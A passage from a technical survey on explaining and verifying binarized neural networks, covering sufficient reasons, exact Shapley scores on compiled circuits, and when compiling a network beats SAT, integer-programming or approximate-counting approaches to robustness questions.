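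We can use the CNF formula only to explain why the network accepts an input. To explain a rejection, we need an OR-decomposable formula for the rejecting class. Negating that formula swaps its ANDs and ORs, which gives a DNNF for the accepting class. So we can explain rejections quickly if we have a DNNF for the inputs the network accepts, and acceptances quickly if we have one for the inputs it rejects. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' proof that one DNNF per class is enough to find a sufficient reason in polynomial time.

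Accepted inputs can be much easier to explain than rejected ones. Some BNNs come from CNF formulas that have no small DNNF. Their accepted inputs are easy to explain from the CNF formula, but no small OR-decomposable formula exists for their rejected inputs.

Zhang and Darwiche (2026) use this weaker requirement in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*. Earlier compilers for general Bayesian network classifiers handled only two classes and produced OBDDs. The new algorithm handles any number of classes. It builds a DNNF for the inputs outside a class, then negates it to get an OR-decomposable class formula. It stops fixing features once the remaining ones can't affect whether the input belongs to the class. They report that it compiles classifiers much faster than the previous best method.

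The algorithm relies on independence between groups of features in a Bayesian network, so it doesn't apply directly to BNNs. The BNN compilers described in the previous sections produce OBDDs, SDDs or d-DNNFs. We can rewrite their OBDDs in OR-decomposable form without making them larger, but that doesn't help with networks that are too hard to compile. The closest thing to a direct attempt is the CNF formula that Bertossi and León built for their housing network. The formula was enough to explain the inputs the network accepts, without converting it to a deterministic circuit. But building it took nearly all of their time, so skipping the conversion would not have saved them much.

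### Three white pixels

The three-pixel explanation comes from the same zero-or-one network for which Shi and colleagues mapped each pixel's influence. They took one correctly classified test image of each digit and found a shortest sufficient reason for its classification. The reason for the zero was the three white pixels, and the reason for the one was two white pixels in the center and patches of black pixels to the left and right.

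The network therefore labels every image with those three white pixels a zero, so at least one eighth of all 2²⁵⁶ possible images get that label. Shi and colleagues kept the three pixels and filled in the other 253 so that the image looked like a one, but the network still labeled it a zero. They also turned the explanation for the one into an image that looked like a zero, and the network labeled it a one. Other pairs of digits gave similar results.

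They conclude that the network has found sets of pixels that separate the training images well, but has not learned the conceptual difference between a zero and a one. This may be why it is easy to fool.

Three pixels are not what makes an image a zero, but the fault lies with the network, not the explanation. The explanation is exact, and the fooling images are real errors. If a classifier labeled every recognizable digit correctly, no image recognizable as a one could contain a sufficient reason for "zero". The example doesn't show how serious the fault is, though. The fooling image is a one with three white pixels where a zero has them. If the network labels the same image correctly without these pixels, then three flips are enough to fool it. That would not be unusual, since test images had similarly low robustness on the two networks that tell ones from twos.

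The same image of a zero may have many other sufficient reasons, some of which may look much more like a zero. A shortest sufficient reason leaves the most pixels free, so it is the easiest to turn into a fooling image. With only one image of each digit, we can't tell how typical a three-pixel reason is.

### Restricting the inputs

A sufficient reason has to hold for all possible images, most of which look like noise. One response is to require it to hold only for plausible images, which might exclude the fooling image. The explanation wouldn't get any longer, because pixel values that fix the label on all images also fix it on any subset of them. It might even shrink from three pixels to two. Under this restriction, the three-pixel explanation would mean that, among real digits, only zeros have ink in these three places. That could be true, and it would be a sensible basis for the decision.

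If a small diagram can represent the set of plausible inputs, we can conjoin it with each class diagram and use the same algorithms as before. Such a diagram is easy to build for inputs within a given Hamming distance of a particular input, but it is much harder to write down a formula for inputs that look like handwritten digits.

The explanation can also be empty when the region is small. The network in the running example rejects every input within distance 1 of 0000, so the empty set is a sufficient reason within that region. This explanation is correct, but it shows only that the label is constant there.

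An explanation can also allow some exceptions. Shi and colleagues contrast their explanations with "anchors", sets of feature values that make the decision very likely but not certain, given some distribution over the other features. On a compiled network we can compute this probability exactly, but it depends heavily on the distribution. Suppose we fix x₁ and x₂ to 0 in the running example, so that the network accepts only if x₃ and x₄ are both 1. If each is 1 with probability 0.1, the network rejects with probability 0.99. If each is 1 with probability 0.9, the network rejects with probability 0.19.

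### Essential features

Zhang and colleagues define two kinds of explanation for a class within a region. A PI-explanation is a sufficient condition, a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the class for every input in the region that has them. Essential features are necessary conditions, the values that all inputs of the class in the region share.

For example, the region of radius 1 around 1000 contains 1000, 0000, 1100, 1010 and 1001. The network in the running example accepts only the last three. All three have x₁ = 1, so this value is essential for acceptance in this region. It isn't sufficient, because the network rejects 1000. The value x₂ = 1 is sufficient, because the network accepts 1100, the only input in the region that has it. It isn't essential, because the network also accepts 1010.

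To find essential features, we fix each feature to 0 and then to 1 in the class diagram. If one of these values makes the diagram always false, the other value is essential. CUDD, the software BDD4BNN uses, has a function for this. It also has functions for listing prime implicants, but applying them to a class diagram alone can give explanations that are too long. The class diagram is 0 outside the region, so its prime implicants must also guarantee that the input lies inside the region. For the region of radius 1 around 0000, any three zeros form a prime implicant of the rejecting class diagram, although the PI-explanation is empty. We can avoid this by checking the diagrams of the other classes instead.

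Zhang and colleagues tried both kinds of explanation on an image of a 1, using a BNN with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 50 neurons. For the PI-explanations, they let only the 28 pixels in the top row vary. They found sets of pixel values in that row that make the network label the image a 2, and others that make the network label it a 5, whatever the values of the row's other pixels. The top row of an MNIST image is normally blank, so ordinary test images would hardly ever expose this weakness.

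They add that changing any one pixel of a PI-explanation would change the prediction, but this doesn't follow from minimality. Minimality only implies that if we stop fixing the pixel, some input that matches the remaining fixed pixels gets a different label. In the hollyhock example, x₁ = x₂ = 1 is a PI-explanation for accepting 1111, but the network still accepts 1011, where x₂ is changed to 0.

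For the essential features, they used the region of radius 4 around the same image and looked at the inputs that the network labels a 2 or a 5. These inputs differ from the original in at most four pixels, so many pixels may be essential only because few can change at once. For example, if only one image in the region had the label 2, all 784 of its pixel values would be essential for that label. The informative ones are those that differ from the original image, because every image in the region with that wrong label must have these pixels flipped. There can be at most four of them for each label.

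## Can exact Shapley scores be computed from a compiled network?

A Shapley score measures how much a feature contributed to a single decision, whereas a sufficient reason treats all of its features alike. Computing these scores exactly is #P-hard for BNNs in general, but takes polynomial time on an OBDD, SDD or d-DNNF if the features are statistically independent.

### The score of one feature

Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula underlying Shapley scores in 1953 as a way to divide a profit among cooperating players. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied it to classifiers under the name SHAP, treating feature values as the players.

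Let v(S) be the probability that the network accepts when we fix the features in S to their values on the explained input and draw the others at random. Suppose we fix all n features one by one in a random order. The Shapley score of feature i is the average change in v at the moment we fix i:

φᵢ = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. A positive score means that the feature's value pushes the network towards acceptance on average, and a negative score means that it pushes towards rejection.

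For the running example, take the accepted input 1100 and assume that all 16 inputs are equally likely. The score of x₁ is then:

| Other features already fixed | Number of sets | Total change in v | Weight of each set | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/96 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 2/96 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 12/96 |

This adds up to 15/96, or 5/32. In this case, symmetry gives the same score more quickly. In any order, the changes add up to the decision minus the average output, so the four scores must sum to 1 − 6/16 = 5/8. The network accepts an input exactly when the number of differences from 1100 in x₁ and x₂ equals the number in x₃ and x₄. All four features therefore play the same role, and each gets 5/32.

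Usually there is no such symmetry, and the formula sums over 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets for each feature, which is 4,096 sets for 13 features and 2⁷⁸³ for a 784-pixel image. Each v(S) is an average over many inputs.

### Counting by agreement

*The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló et al., 2020) avoids going through every set of features by grouping the accepted inputs by how many feature values they share with the explained input, or equivalently by their Hamming distance from it.

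An input counts towards v(S) only if it agrees with the explained input on all of S. If it agrees on ℓ features, it counts for C(ℓ, k) sets of size k, whichever ℓ features they are. To score feature i, let a_ℓ be the number of accepted inputs that keep i's value and agree on exactly ℓ of the other features. Let b_ℓ be the same number for inputs with i flipped. Under uniform inputs, the total change in v over all sets of size k is

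(1/2ⁿ⁻ᵏ) · Σ C(ℓ, k)·(a_ℓ − b_ℓ).

We can compute these numbers with the usual model-counting pass, except that each gate of a smooth d-DNNF stores a list of counts instead of a single count. At an OR gate, we add the lists entry by entry. At an AND gate, we multiply entry i of one list by entry j of the other and add the product to entry i + j, because a partial input that agrees on i features on one side combines with one that agrees on j features on the other.

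On an OBDD, this means that following an edge that matches the explained input moves the list up by one place. For 1100, the nodes below the root have these lists:

| Node | Accepted completions that agree on 0, 1, 2, … features |
|---|---|
| D1 | 1, 0 |
| D2 | 0, 1 |
| C0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| C1 | 0, 2, 0 |
| C2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| B0 | 1, 0, 2, 0 |
| B1 | 0, 2, 0, 1 |

Each list adds up to the node's model count. B1 covers the inputs with x₁ = 1 and B0 those with x₁ = 0, so the differences a_ℓ − b_ℓ are −1, 2, −2 and 1. For k = 1, the formula gives (1·2 − 2·2 + 3·1)/8 = 1/8, as in the table of contributions.

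A longer version, *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021), skips the smoothing step. If one input of an OR gate leaves out m variables, the algorithm multiplies in the binomial coefficients C(m, 0), C(m, 1) and so on. These add up to 2ᵐ, as in the doubling rule for skipped variables, but they separate the assignments by how many of the skipped variables agree with the instance being explained. Computing one score takes O(|C|·n²) time on a circuit with |C| edges, ignoring the cost of arithmetic on very large numbers.

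A polynomial-time computation can still be slow. For a single BNN neuron that reads 784 pixels, the bound is on the order of 10¹¹ steps per pixel. Using an OBDD reduces this bound by about a factor of n, because each of its AND gates adds only one variable, which requires only shifting a list.

### Why determinism matters here

The Shapley scores for an input add up to the decision minus the average output, so one can work out the model count from them. Computing the scores is therefore at least as hard as counting models. Arenas and colleagues conclude that the problem is #P-hard for circuits that are only decomposable and for circuits that are only deterministic. A DNNF is enough for finding a sufficient reason but not for computing Shapley scores. Computing the scores directly from a BNN is also #P-hard, because any CNF formula can be turned into a BNN of polynomial size.

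Shapley scores are harder to approximate than model counts. A fast randomized algorithm can estimate the model count of an OR of ANDs to within any chosen percentage. Arenas and colleagues prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, no such algorithm exists for Shapley scores, even if each AND has at most two variables and no negations. For ORs of ANDs without negations, they also rule out an efficient way to tell which of two features has the higher score.

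Sampling random orders can still estimate a score to within a fixed absolute error, but this may be too coarse for images. If all 784 scores have the same sign, their average size is at most 1/784, or about 0.0013, and an error of 0.01 would be more than seven times that.

### The assumed distribution

The algorithm also works if the features have different probabilities of being 1, as long as they are independent. Each gate then stores sums of expected values instead of counts. The choice of probabilities can change the scores substantially. If each feature in the running example is 1 with probability 0.9, the scores at 1100 are about 0.002 for each of the two 1s and 0.474 for each of the two 0s. The 0s score higher because the network accepts inputs with exactly two 1s, and a typical input has too few 0s. The sufficient reason contains all four values under both distributions.

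The Shapley score has two versions, which can differ only when features depend on each other. The conditional version draws the free features from inputs that match the fixed values, while the marginal version draws them regardless of those values.

For the marginal version, the circuit algorithm can also use a set of real records as the distribution. We run it once per record, setting each feature's probability to its value in that record (0 or 1), and average the results. This works because the score is linear in v. But this method evaluates the network on mixtures of the explained input and a record, which may be unrealistic.

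### The housing experiment

Bertossi and León tested the circuit algorithm on their BNN for Californian house prices. The data consist of 20,640 records from the 1990 census. Eight of the 13 binary features indicate whether a quantity such as income or latitude is above average, and the other five encode the location relative to the ocean. They computed all 13 scores for up to 100 inputs, using the uniform distribution:

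| Method | Time for 100 inputs |
|---|---|
| Shapley formula, with the BNN as a black box | 7.7 hours |
| Circuit algorithm on the compiled network | 4.2 minutes |

Both methods gave identical scores, and the circuit was about 110 times faster once compiled. Compilation itself took 1.3 hours.

However, the black-box method could have been much faster. Bertossi and León had already computed the network's label for all 8,192 possible inputs. With such a table, averaging out one feature at a time gives v(S) for every set S in 53,248 averages. The 13 scores then take another 53,248 subtractions, plus the weighting, so 100 inputs should take seconds. The experiment confirms that the compiled route gives correct scores, but it doesn't show that this route is faster than an efficient black-box method.

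The uniform distribution also fits these data badly. Exactly one of the five location features is true in any real record, but only 5 of the 32 possible combinations meet this condition. About 84% of the inputs in each average therefore describe impossible locations. Bertossi and León acknowledge that the uniform distribution misses dependencies between features, and suggest using the data's own distribution or adding logical constraints.

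### Width and depth

The hardness result for BNNs leaves open which networks are hard. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied how the answer depends on a network's shape:

| What is bounded | Computing exact Shapley scores |
|---|---|
| Depth | NP-hard, even with one hidden layer |
| Width | polynomial, but the exponent may grow with the width |
| Width and neuron thresholds | polynomial, with an exponent that does not depend on either |

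The hardness proof encodes CNF formulas as shallow networks. If every neuron must read all of its possible inputs, the conversion by de Colnet and Marquis adds only a fixed number of layers, so limiting depth still doesn't remove the hardness.

For the other two results, they compile the BNN into a tensor train, a chain of small arrays, one per feature. Each feature value selects a matrix from its array, and multiplying the selected matrices gives the network's output. An OBDD that tests every variable on every path can be written this way, with a 1 in a matrix wherever an edge leads from one node to another. Compiling the BNN takes time proportional to Rᵂ times a polynomial, where W is the network's width and R is the largest number of true literals any neuron needs to fire.

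This agrees with the bound on OBDD size from the first hidden layer. A diagram that keeps one count per first-layer neuron can stop each count at that neuron's threshold. With w neurons and thresholds of at most R, it needs at most (R + 1)ʷ nodes per level. For five neurons, the bound is 1,024 nodes if no threshold exceeds 3, but about 9 trillion if the thresholds are near 392, as they may be for neurons that read 784 pixels. A threshold of 3 makes sense mainly for a neuron with few inputs.

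For independent features, the diagram method requires only the first hidden layer to be narrow, so its result is slightly stronger than one that limits the whole network's width. The tensor-train method covers more distributions. It can compute the marginal score over a set of records, and it can handle Markov chains, in which each feature depends on the previous one. Marzouk and colleagues also prove that many processors working in parallel can compute the scores very quickly from a finished tensor train. None of these results guarantees fast scores for a digit network with 100 neurons in its first layer.

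*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes exact scores without compiling the network. The method starts with all feature sets in one group and uses neural network verification to bound how much the feature being scored can change the output for any set in the group. If the bounds are too loose, it picks another feature and splits the group into the sets that contain it and those that don't. Adding up the bounds, each multiplied by its group's total weight in the Shapley formula, gives lower and upper limits on the score, which eventually meet.

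The method reportedly handles search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could, though the number of groups can still grow exponentially. It finishes at once on linear models and does well when the output is close to linear within each group. Sign activations make a BNN's output jump, so BNNs may be hard for it.

### Can the scores mislead?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, tested how well the popular SHAP software approximates exact scores. They trained decision trees on six datasets with binary features, converted the trees to d-DNNFs and computed exact scores for 3,200 inputs. The software ranked all features in the correct order for only 113 inputs (3.5%). This measure is strict, since swapping two features with nearly equal scores counts as an error.

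They then found what they consider a deeper problem with the exact scores. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero score. This happens in the running example at the rejected input 1110, where the three 1s are the only sufficient reason:

| Feature | Relevant? | Score, uniform inputs | Score, each feature 1 with probability 0.9 |
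|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ and x₃, each | yes | −0.156 | −0.053 |
| x₄ | no | 0.094 | 0.109 |

Once the three features equal to 1 are fixed, x₄ cannot change the output. But the score also averages over cases where some of those three are unknown, and in those cases x₄ = 0 makes it more likely that exactly two features are 1. Under the second distribution, x₄ has the largest score in absolute value, although it is irrelevant.

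A relevant feature can also have a score of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva's example is the function (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃) at the accepted input 111. The values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 together form a sufficient reason, so x₁ is relevant. Fixing x₁ raises the probability of acceptance by 1/4 if only x₂ is already fixed, lowers it by 1/4 if only x₃ is, and otherwise changes nothing. The two effects cancel, so x₁ has a score of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for functions of any number of variables.

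One reply is that relevance and Shapley scores measure different things. Arenas and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with an example that supports this. In it, a conference accepts a paper if it follows the guidelines and either has a deep theoretical result or offers both a new framework and nice applications. One accepted paper has everything except the deep result. The missing result is irrelevant because the other three features guarantee acceptance, but it has a Shapley score of −9/64. The negative score is reasonable as an average, because if we know little else about a paper, learning that it lacks a deep result makes acceptance less likely.

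*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply, pointing out that the scores for a single classifier can be zero for a crucial feature and largest for one that plays no part in any explanation or adversarial example. It adds that advocates of the scores had promised more, including that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. The formula guarantees this only for features that the function ignores on every input, which is much weaker than many users would expect. The scores correctly describe average effects, but they may mislead someone trying to find the pixels that fixed a label.

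Another reply keeps Shapley's formula but changes v. For example, we can set v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the decision and to 0 otherwise. At 1110, the three features set to 1 then get 1/3 each and x₄ gets 0. With this v, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, and scores no longer depend on the distribution. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) also considers other measures derived from the Shapley value to be viable candidates for fixing the problem.

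The repair can be hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva note that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for d-DNNFs. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute a score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features on every d-DNNF. The argument does not rule out fast algorithms for more restricted forms, such as decision trees, where relevance is easy to decide. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest listing all sufficient reasons and ranking features by how often they appear, with more weight for shorter reasons, but the list can be exponentially long.

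## When does compiling once beat solving each question from scratch?

Suppose compiling a network takes time C, and each question then takes time a on the diagram. Answering the same question directly from the network takes time s. For N questions, the total is C + N·a with compilation and N·s without it, so compiling is faster once N exceeds

C/(s − a).

This is the break-even number. If s is no larger than a, compiling never pays off.

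Bertossi and León's housing experiment gives all three times. Compilation took 1.3 hours, or 4,680 seconds. Computing the Shapley scores for one input took about 2.5 seconds on the circuit (a) and 277 seconds with the network as a black box (s). The break-even number is 4,680/(277 − 2.5), or about 17 inputs, but it depends on the method used to measure s. If we compute the scores from a table of all the network's outputs, s is smaller than a, and compiling never saves time.

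Only questions that the same diagram can answer count towards N. A diagram of the whole network serves every input, but Zhang and colleagues could build one only for fully connected networks with at most 36 inputs. A diagram for the region around one image serves only that region. Suppose we want to know, for each of the 10,000 MNIST test images, whether five pixel flips can change its label. We would have to compile 10,000 regions and query each diagram once. In 2021, compiling a region of this size took 403 seconds on average for a 784-input network with four hidden layers of 50 neurons. At that speed, the whole test set would take about 47 days.

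Zhang and colleagues point out that a diagram compiled for one region can sometimes be reused for another. For example, a diagram for the images within five pixel flips of one image also covers those within three flips of any image two flips away. But two test images usually differ in far more pixels than that, so reuse mainly helps when the radius around a single image changes.

### Searching for one bad input with a SAT solver

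A solver must either find an adversarial input in a region or prove that there is none. Narodytska and colleagues translated the network into CNF and ran an ordinary SAT solver. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) instead modified the solver to handle cardinality constraints directly.

The solver MiniSatCS keeps a running count of the true and false literals in each constraint. In the running example, h₁ fires when at least two of the four inputs are 1. The solver infers that h₁ fires as soon as it has set two inputs to 1, and that h₁ does not fire as soon as it has set three to 0. It can also infer inputs from the output. If it has set h₁ to fire and two inputs to 0, it sets the other two to 1. An ordinary solver has to derive the same values through many clauses and auxiliary variables.

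Jia and Rinard also trained their networks to be easy to verify. They allowed weights of 0, so that a neuron could ignore some of its inputs, and they penalized high thresholds. Verification time depended heavily on how the zeros were distributed. Two small convolutional networks for MNIST had nearly the same accuracy, about 97.5%, and a similar share of zero weights. One took an average of 965 seconds per image to verify, while the other, whose zeros were spread much more evenly over the layers, took 0.0004 seconds. For a larger convolutional network, the penalty on thresholds reduced the average time from 2,200 seconds to 0.3 seconds, while accuracy fell from 99.0% to 97.1%.

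On the full test set, the larger network took 2.3 seconds per image on average, and about 1% of the images reached the two-minute limit. These times are for a different kind of region from those in the compilation experiments, one where every pixel may change at once, but only by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The network first rounds each pixel to a multiple of 0.61, so a completely black pixel still rounds to 0 after any allowed change. Most of a digit image is black, so the region is much smaller than the 0.3 limit suggests.

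A standard attack, which follows the network's gradients to look for adversarial images, found none for 91% of the test images on the smaller network, but the solver proved that only 36% were safe.

In 2025, Yang, Tan and colleagues built native support for BNN constraints into CryptoMiniSat, a more advanced solver (*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*). They tested it on 960 robustness questions from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019). The questions allow up to five pixel flips, and the networks have 100 binary inputs and 70 to 400 hidden neurons. The new solver answered every question, taking about one second on average and at most 75 seconds. MiniSatCS also answered them all, taking about three seconds on average and at most 309 seconds.

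### Integer programming on larger networks

In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) answer the same kind of question with an optimization solver. Each neuron becomes a variable that must be 0 or 1, and linear inequalities relate it to the neurons in the layer below. The solver maximizes the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. If the maximum isn't positive, no input in the region gets a wrong label.

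An optimization solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper bound on the true maximum. It then splits the problem into cases until the bound is tight enough. For BNNs, the first bound is very loose, because a neuron that is half on satisfies the inequalities under almost any input. Kim and Luedtke improve the method in two ways:

- Earlier programs solved a separate problem for each of the nine wrong classes. Kim and Luedtke combine them into one problem in which the solver also chooses the wrong class.
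- They go through the network layer by layer and look for neurons whose output can't change within the region, and for pairs of neurons that rule out some combination of outputs, such as both being 1. They then add these facts to the problem as extra constraints.

BDD4BNN computes the exact set of values that can reach each layer, while Kim and Luedtke use a larger set that is easy to describe with facts about one or two neurons. The larger set is less precise but takes much less computation, and it is often enough to answer a single existence question.

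The tests used nine networks that read 784-pixel grayscale images of digits and have between 200 and 1,100 hidden neurons. Their error rates range from 7.5% down to 2.3%. Solving the combined problem alone settled 376 of 445 questions within the one-hour limit, taking 212 seconds on average. Adding the extra constraints settled 431 and cut the average to 25 seconds. Both times are geometric means, which give less weight to slow questions. The average number of cases fell from 9,228 to 7. For the largest network, questions took 68 seconds on average, and one of 25 hit the time limit.

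By comparison, the largest networks that Zhang and colleagues compiled, even for small regions, had 200 hidden neurons. The most accurate network in their 2021 experiments misclassified 12% of the test digits. Kim and Luedtke also define regions differently. They limit the total change in brightness over all pixels, so a limit of 4 allows four pixels to flip completely from black to white, or many small changes spread over the image.

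With these times we can estimate a break-even number for existence questions. Kim and Luedtke's smallest network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and a question about it took 7 seconds on average. The 784-input network with four layers of 50 neurons has the same number of hidden neurons. Once it is compiled, checking whether the diagram of a wrong class is empty takes almost no time, so a is close to 0:

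| Radius | Average compilation time in 2021 | Break-even number if s = 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 seconds | about 2 |
| 5 | 403 seconds | about 58 |
| 6 | 11,058 seconds (nine of ten images) | about 1,580 |

These figures are rough because the networks, regions and computers all differ. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues needed 74 seconds at radius 4 and 2,659 seconds at radius 5 for a network of the same shape. Those times would raise the break-even numbers to about 11 and 380.

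Compiling isn't worthwhile for checking whether one image is safe, because that takes only one question. Finding a sufficient reason within the region takes one question per pixel, or 784 in total. At 7 seconds each, the questions would take about an hour and a half, so one such explanation would justify compiling at radius 5. At radius 6, about two explanations would be needed to justify it.

Methods that solve each question separately can also reuse some work. The formula for a BNN is the same for every image, so Jia and Rinard store it, which makes setup for each question about ten times faster for their large networks. Kim and Luedtke suggest, as future work, sharing the extra constraints between related questions, which would lower s and raise the break-even number.

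### How approximate counting works

Baluta and colleagues prove that counting adversarial inputs is #P-hard for BNNs, so their tool NPAQ only estimates the count. It translates the network and the question into CNF and passes the formula to ApproxMC, an approximate model counter.

Auxiliary variables added in the translation can inflate the count. For example, Baluta and colleagues encode "x₁ and x₃ are both 1" with an auxiliary variable that can be either 0 or 1 in the only solution, so the formula has two satisfying assignments instead of one. ApproxMC avoids this by counting only distinct settings of the input variables.

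ApproxMC estimates a large count by adding random parity constraints. Each constraint requires an odd (or even) number of the variables in a random subset to be 1, which on average removes half of the solutions. After m constraints, few enough solutions are left for a SAT solver to list them all. If n remain, the estimate is n·2ᵐ.

The network in the running example accepts six inputs. If we require an odd number of 1s among x₁ and x₃, four of the six remain and the estimate is 4·2 = 8. If we require an odd number of 1s among x₁, x₂ and x₃, three remain and the estimate is 3·2 = 6, which is correct. ApproxMC repeats the process with new random constraints and takes the median estimate, which makes a bad result less likely.

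The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies between the true count divided by 1 + ε and the true count multiplied by 1 + ε. Baluta and colleagues use ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so if there are 1,000 adversarial inputs, the estimate falls between 556 and 1,800 at least 80% of the time.

These estimates are accurate enough to tell whether errors are common or rare, but not to rank similar networks. Two networks with the same estimate can have true counts that differ by a factor of up to 3.24 (1.8²), even when both estimates are within the tolerance. Baluta and colleagues nevertheless draw conclusions from average counts as close as 561 and 664.

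The estimates may be more accurate in practice than guaranteed. When Baluta and colleagues lowered ε from 0.8 to 0.1 for three questions, the results changed by at most about 10%, but the runs took about 16 times as long.

NPAQ's main advantage is that it can handle very large input spaces. Baluta and colleagues used it on networks that predict from 66 binary features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They asked how often changing only the person's race, gender or marital status would raise the prediction from below this amount to above it. For a network with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, each estimate took 16 to 20 minutes, even though there are 2⁶⁶ possible inputs. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues could not compile a network with 64 inputs and only ten hidden neurons over its full input space.

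Across all applications, NPAQ finished 97.1% of 1,056 questions within 24 hours. Most failures involved the network with three hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons.

### Compilation against approximate counting

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared BDD4BNN with NPAQ on 120 counting questions, covering four networks, ten images and three radii. BDD4BNN answered all of them. NPAQ ran out of time on five. The table gives average times in seconds for the other 115, with NPAQ first and BDD4BNN second:

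| Inputs | Hidden layers | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 271 / 0.65 | 920 / 23 | 3,862 / 662 |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 188 / 0.14 | 396 / 2.0 | 1,862 / 45 |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 363 / 2.0 | 3,764 / 63 | 9,008 / 1,505 |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 3,831 / 5.5 | 4,634 / 5.7 | 7,979 / 6.4 |

The reported speed-ups range from 5 to 1,340 times. For the three networks with 100 inputs, the advantage shrinks quickly as the radius grows, because compilation time rises faster than NPAQ's. For the network with 784 inputs, the advantage grows with the radius. However, the averages at radius 3 and 4 cover only eight of the ten images, and none of the regions around those eight contains an adversarial input.

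BDD4BNN was faster in every cell of the table, so the break-even number is below 1 and compiling was worthwhile even for a single count. For the first network at radius 4, compilation took 653 of the 662 seconds, leaving about 9 for counting. The formula gives 653/(3,862 − 9), or 0.17. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 360 questions and again found their tool hundreds of times faster on average.

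When checked against the exact counts, 19 of NPAQ's 115 estimates were too high to be within the tolerance and 7 were too low. An error probability of 20% allows up to 23 misses on average, so 26 looks like ordinary sampling noise.

However, the safe radii reported in the same paper imply that 36 of the 115 regions contain no adversarial inputs. For these regions, the SAT solver proves that there is no solution, so the count of 0 is exact. This leaves 26 misses among 79 estimates, when at most about 16 would be expected. If the guarantee held and the errors were independent, so many misses would occur less than 1% of the time. The misses could come from NPAQ, from the exact counts, or from a difference between the questions the two tools answered.

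At least one of the exact figures seems to be wrong. For the network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, the paper reports that 97% of the inputs within radius 4 are adversarial, averaged over nine images. But its search for safe radii found that for four of the ten images, at most 3% of these inputs are adversarial, so the average can't be higher than about 68%.

### Checking every image

The comparison leaves out the simplest method, which is to run the network on every image in the region. A 100-pixel image has 4,087,976 images within distance 4. A BNN this small needs only a few thousand bitwise operations per image, so one processor core could reasonably process a million images per second. At that speed, an exact count would take about four seconds, less than either tool needed at this radius.

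The largest robustness questions in Baluta and colleagues' study each involve about 75 million images. Checking these one at a time would take about 75 seconds at a million images per second, although Baluta and colleagues say such regions are too large to check this way. NPAQ failed to answer some of these questions in 24 hours.

Enumeration becomes impractical as images get larger. For 784 pixels, it would take over four hours at radius 4 and about a month at radius 5. In 2021, compiling the network with four layers of 50 neurons took 17 and 403 seconds at those radii. Compiling a region therefore helps most when the network has many inputs and narrow layers, but most of the comparison uses 100-pixel networks.

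### A faster approximate counter

Yang and colleagues also built native BNN constraints into ApproxMC. The new counter doesn't need NPAQ's auxiliary variables, so its formulas are much shorter. They ran it on the same 960 questions as their SAT solver, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per question:

| Counter | Type | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| ApproxMC with native BNN constraints | approximate | 868 |
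| ApproxMC with linear constraints | approximate | 816 |
| ApproxMC with CNF | approximate | 770 |
| Ganak | exact | 424 |
| PBCount | exact | 0 |

Yang and colleagues report average times that count every failure as 10,000 seconds. Removing those penalties, we estimate that the new counter took about 190 seconds on average for the questions it answered, compared with about 770 seconds for the CNF version. That makes it roughly four times faster, even though it answered more questions. The 218-fold speed-up in the abstract applies only to counts with a checked certificate, on the 41 or fewer questions for which both methods could produce one.

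None of these counters is a BNN compiler like BDD4BNN, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is faster today. If the new counter had been four times faster than NPAQ on the questions from 2021, compilation would still have been at least ten times faster than the new counter at radius 2 and 3. At radius 4, it would have been only about 1.5 times faster for the two networks with 100 neurons in their first hidden layer. At radius 5, compiling these two networks took about 17,000 seconds on average in the cases that finished, so approximate counting would probably have been faster for a single count.

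Compilation can still be faster when we need several counts. Without it, estimating how many of a region's images the network assigns to each of ten classes takes ten runs of an approximate counter, or about 32 minutes at 190 seconds per run. In 2021, compiling the same two networks at radius 4 took about 11 and 24 minutes on average, and the compiled diagrams give all ten counts exactly. We can also use the diagrams to find things that no single count can show, such as which pixels all the misclassified images share.

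### Can we trust the answers?

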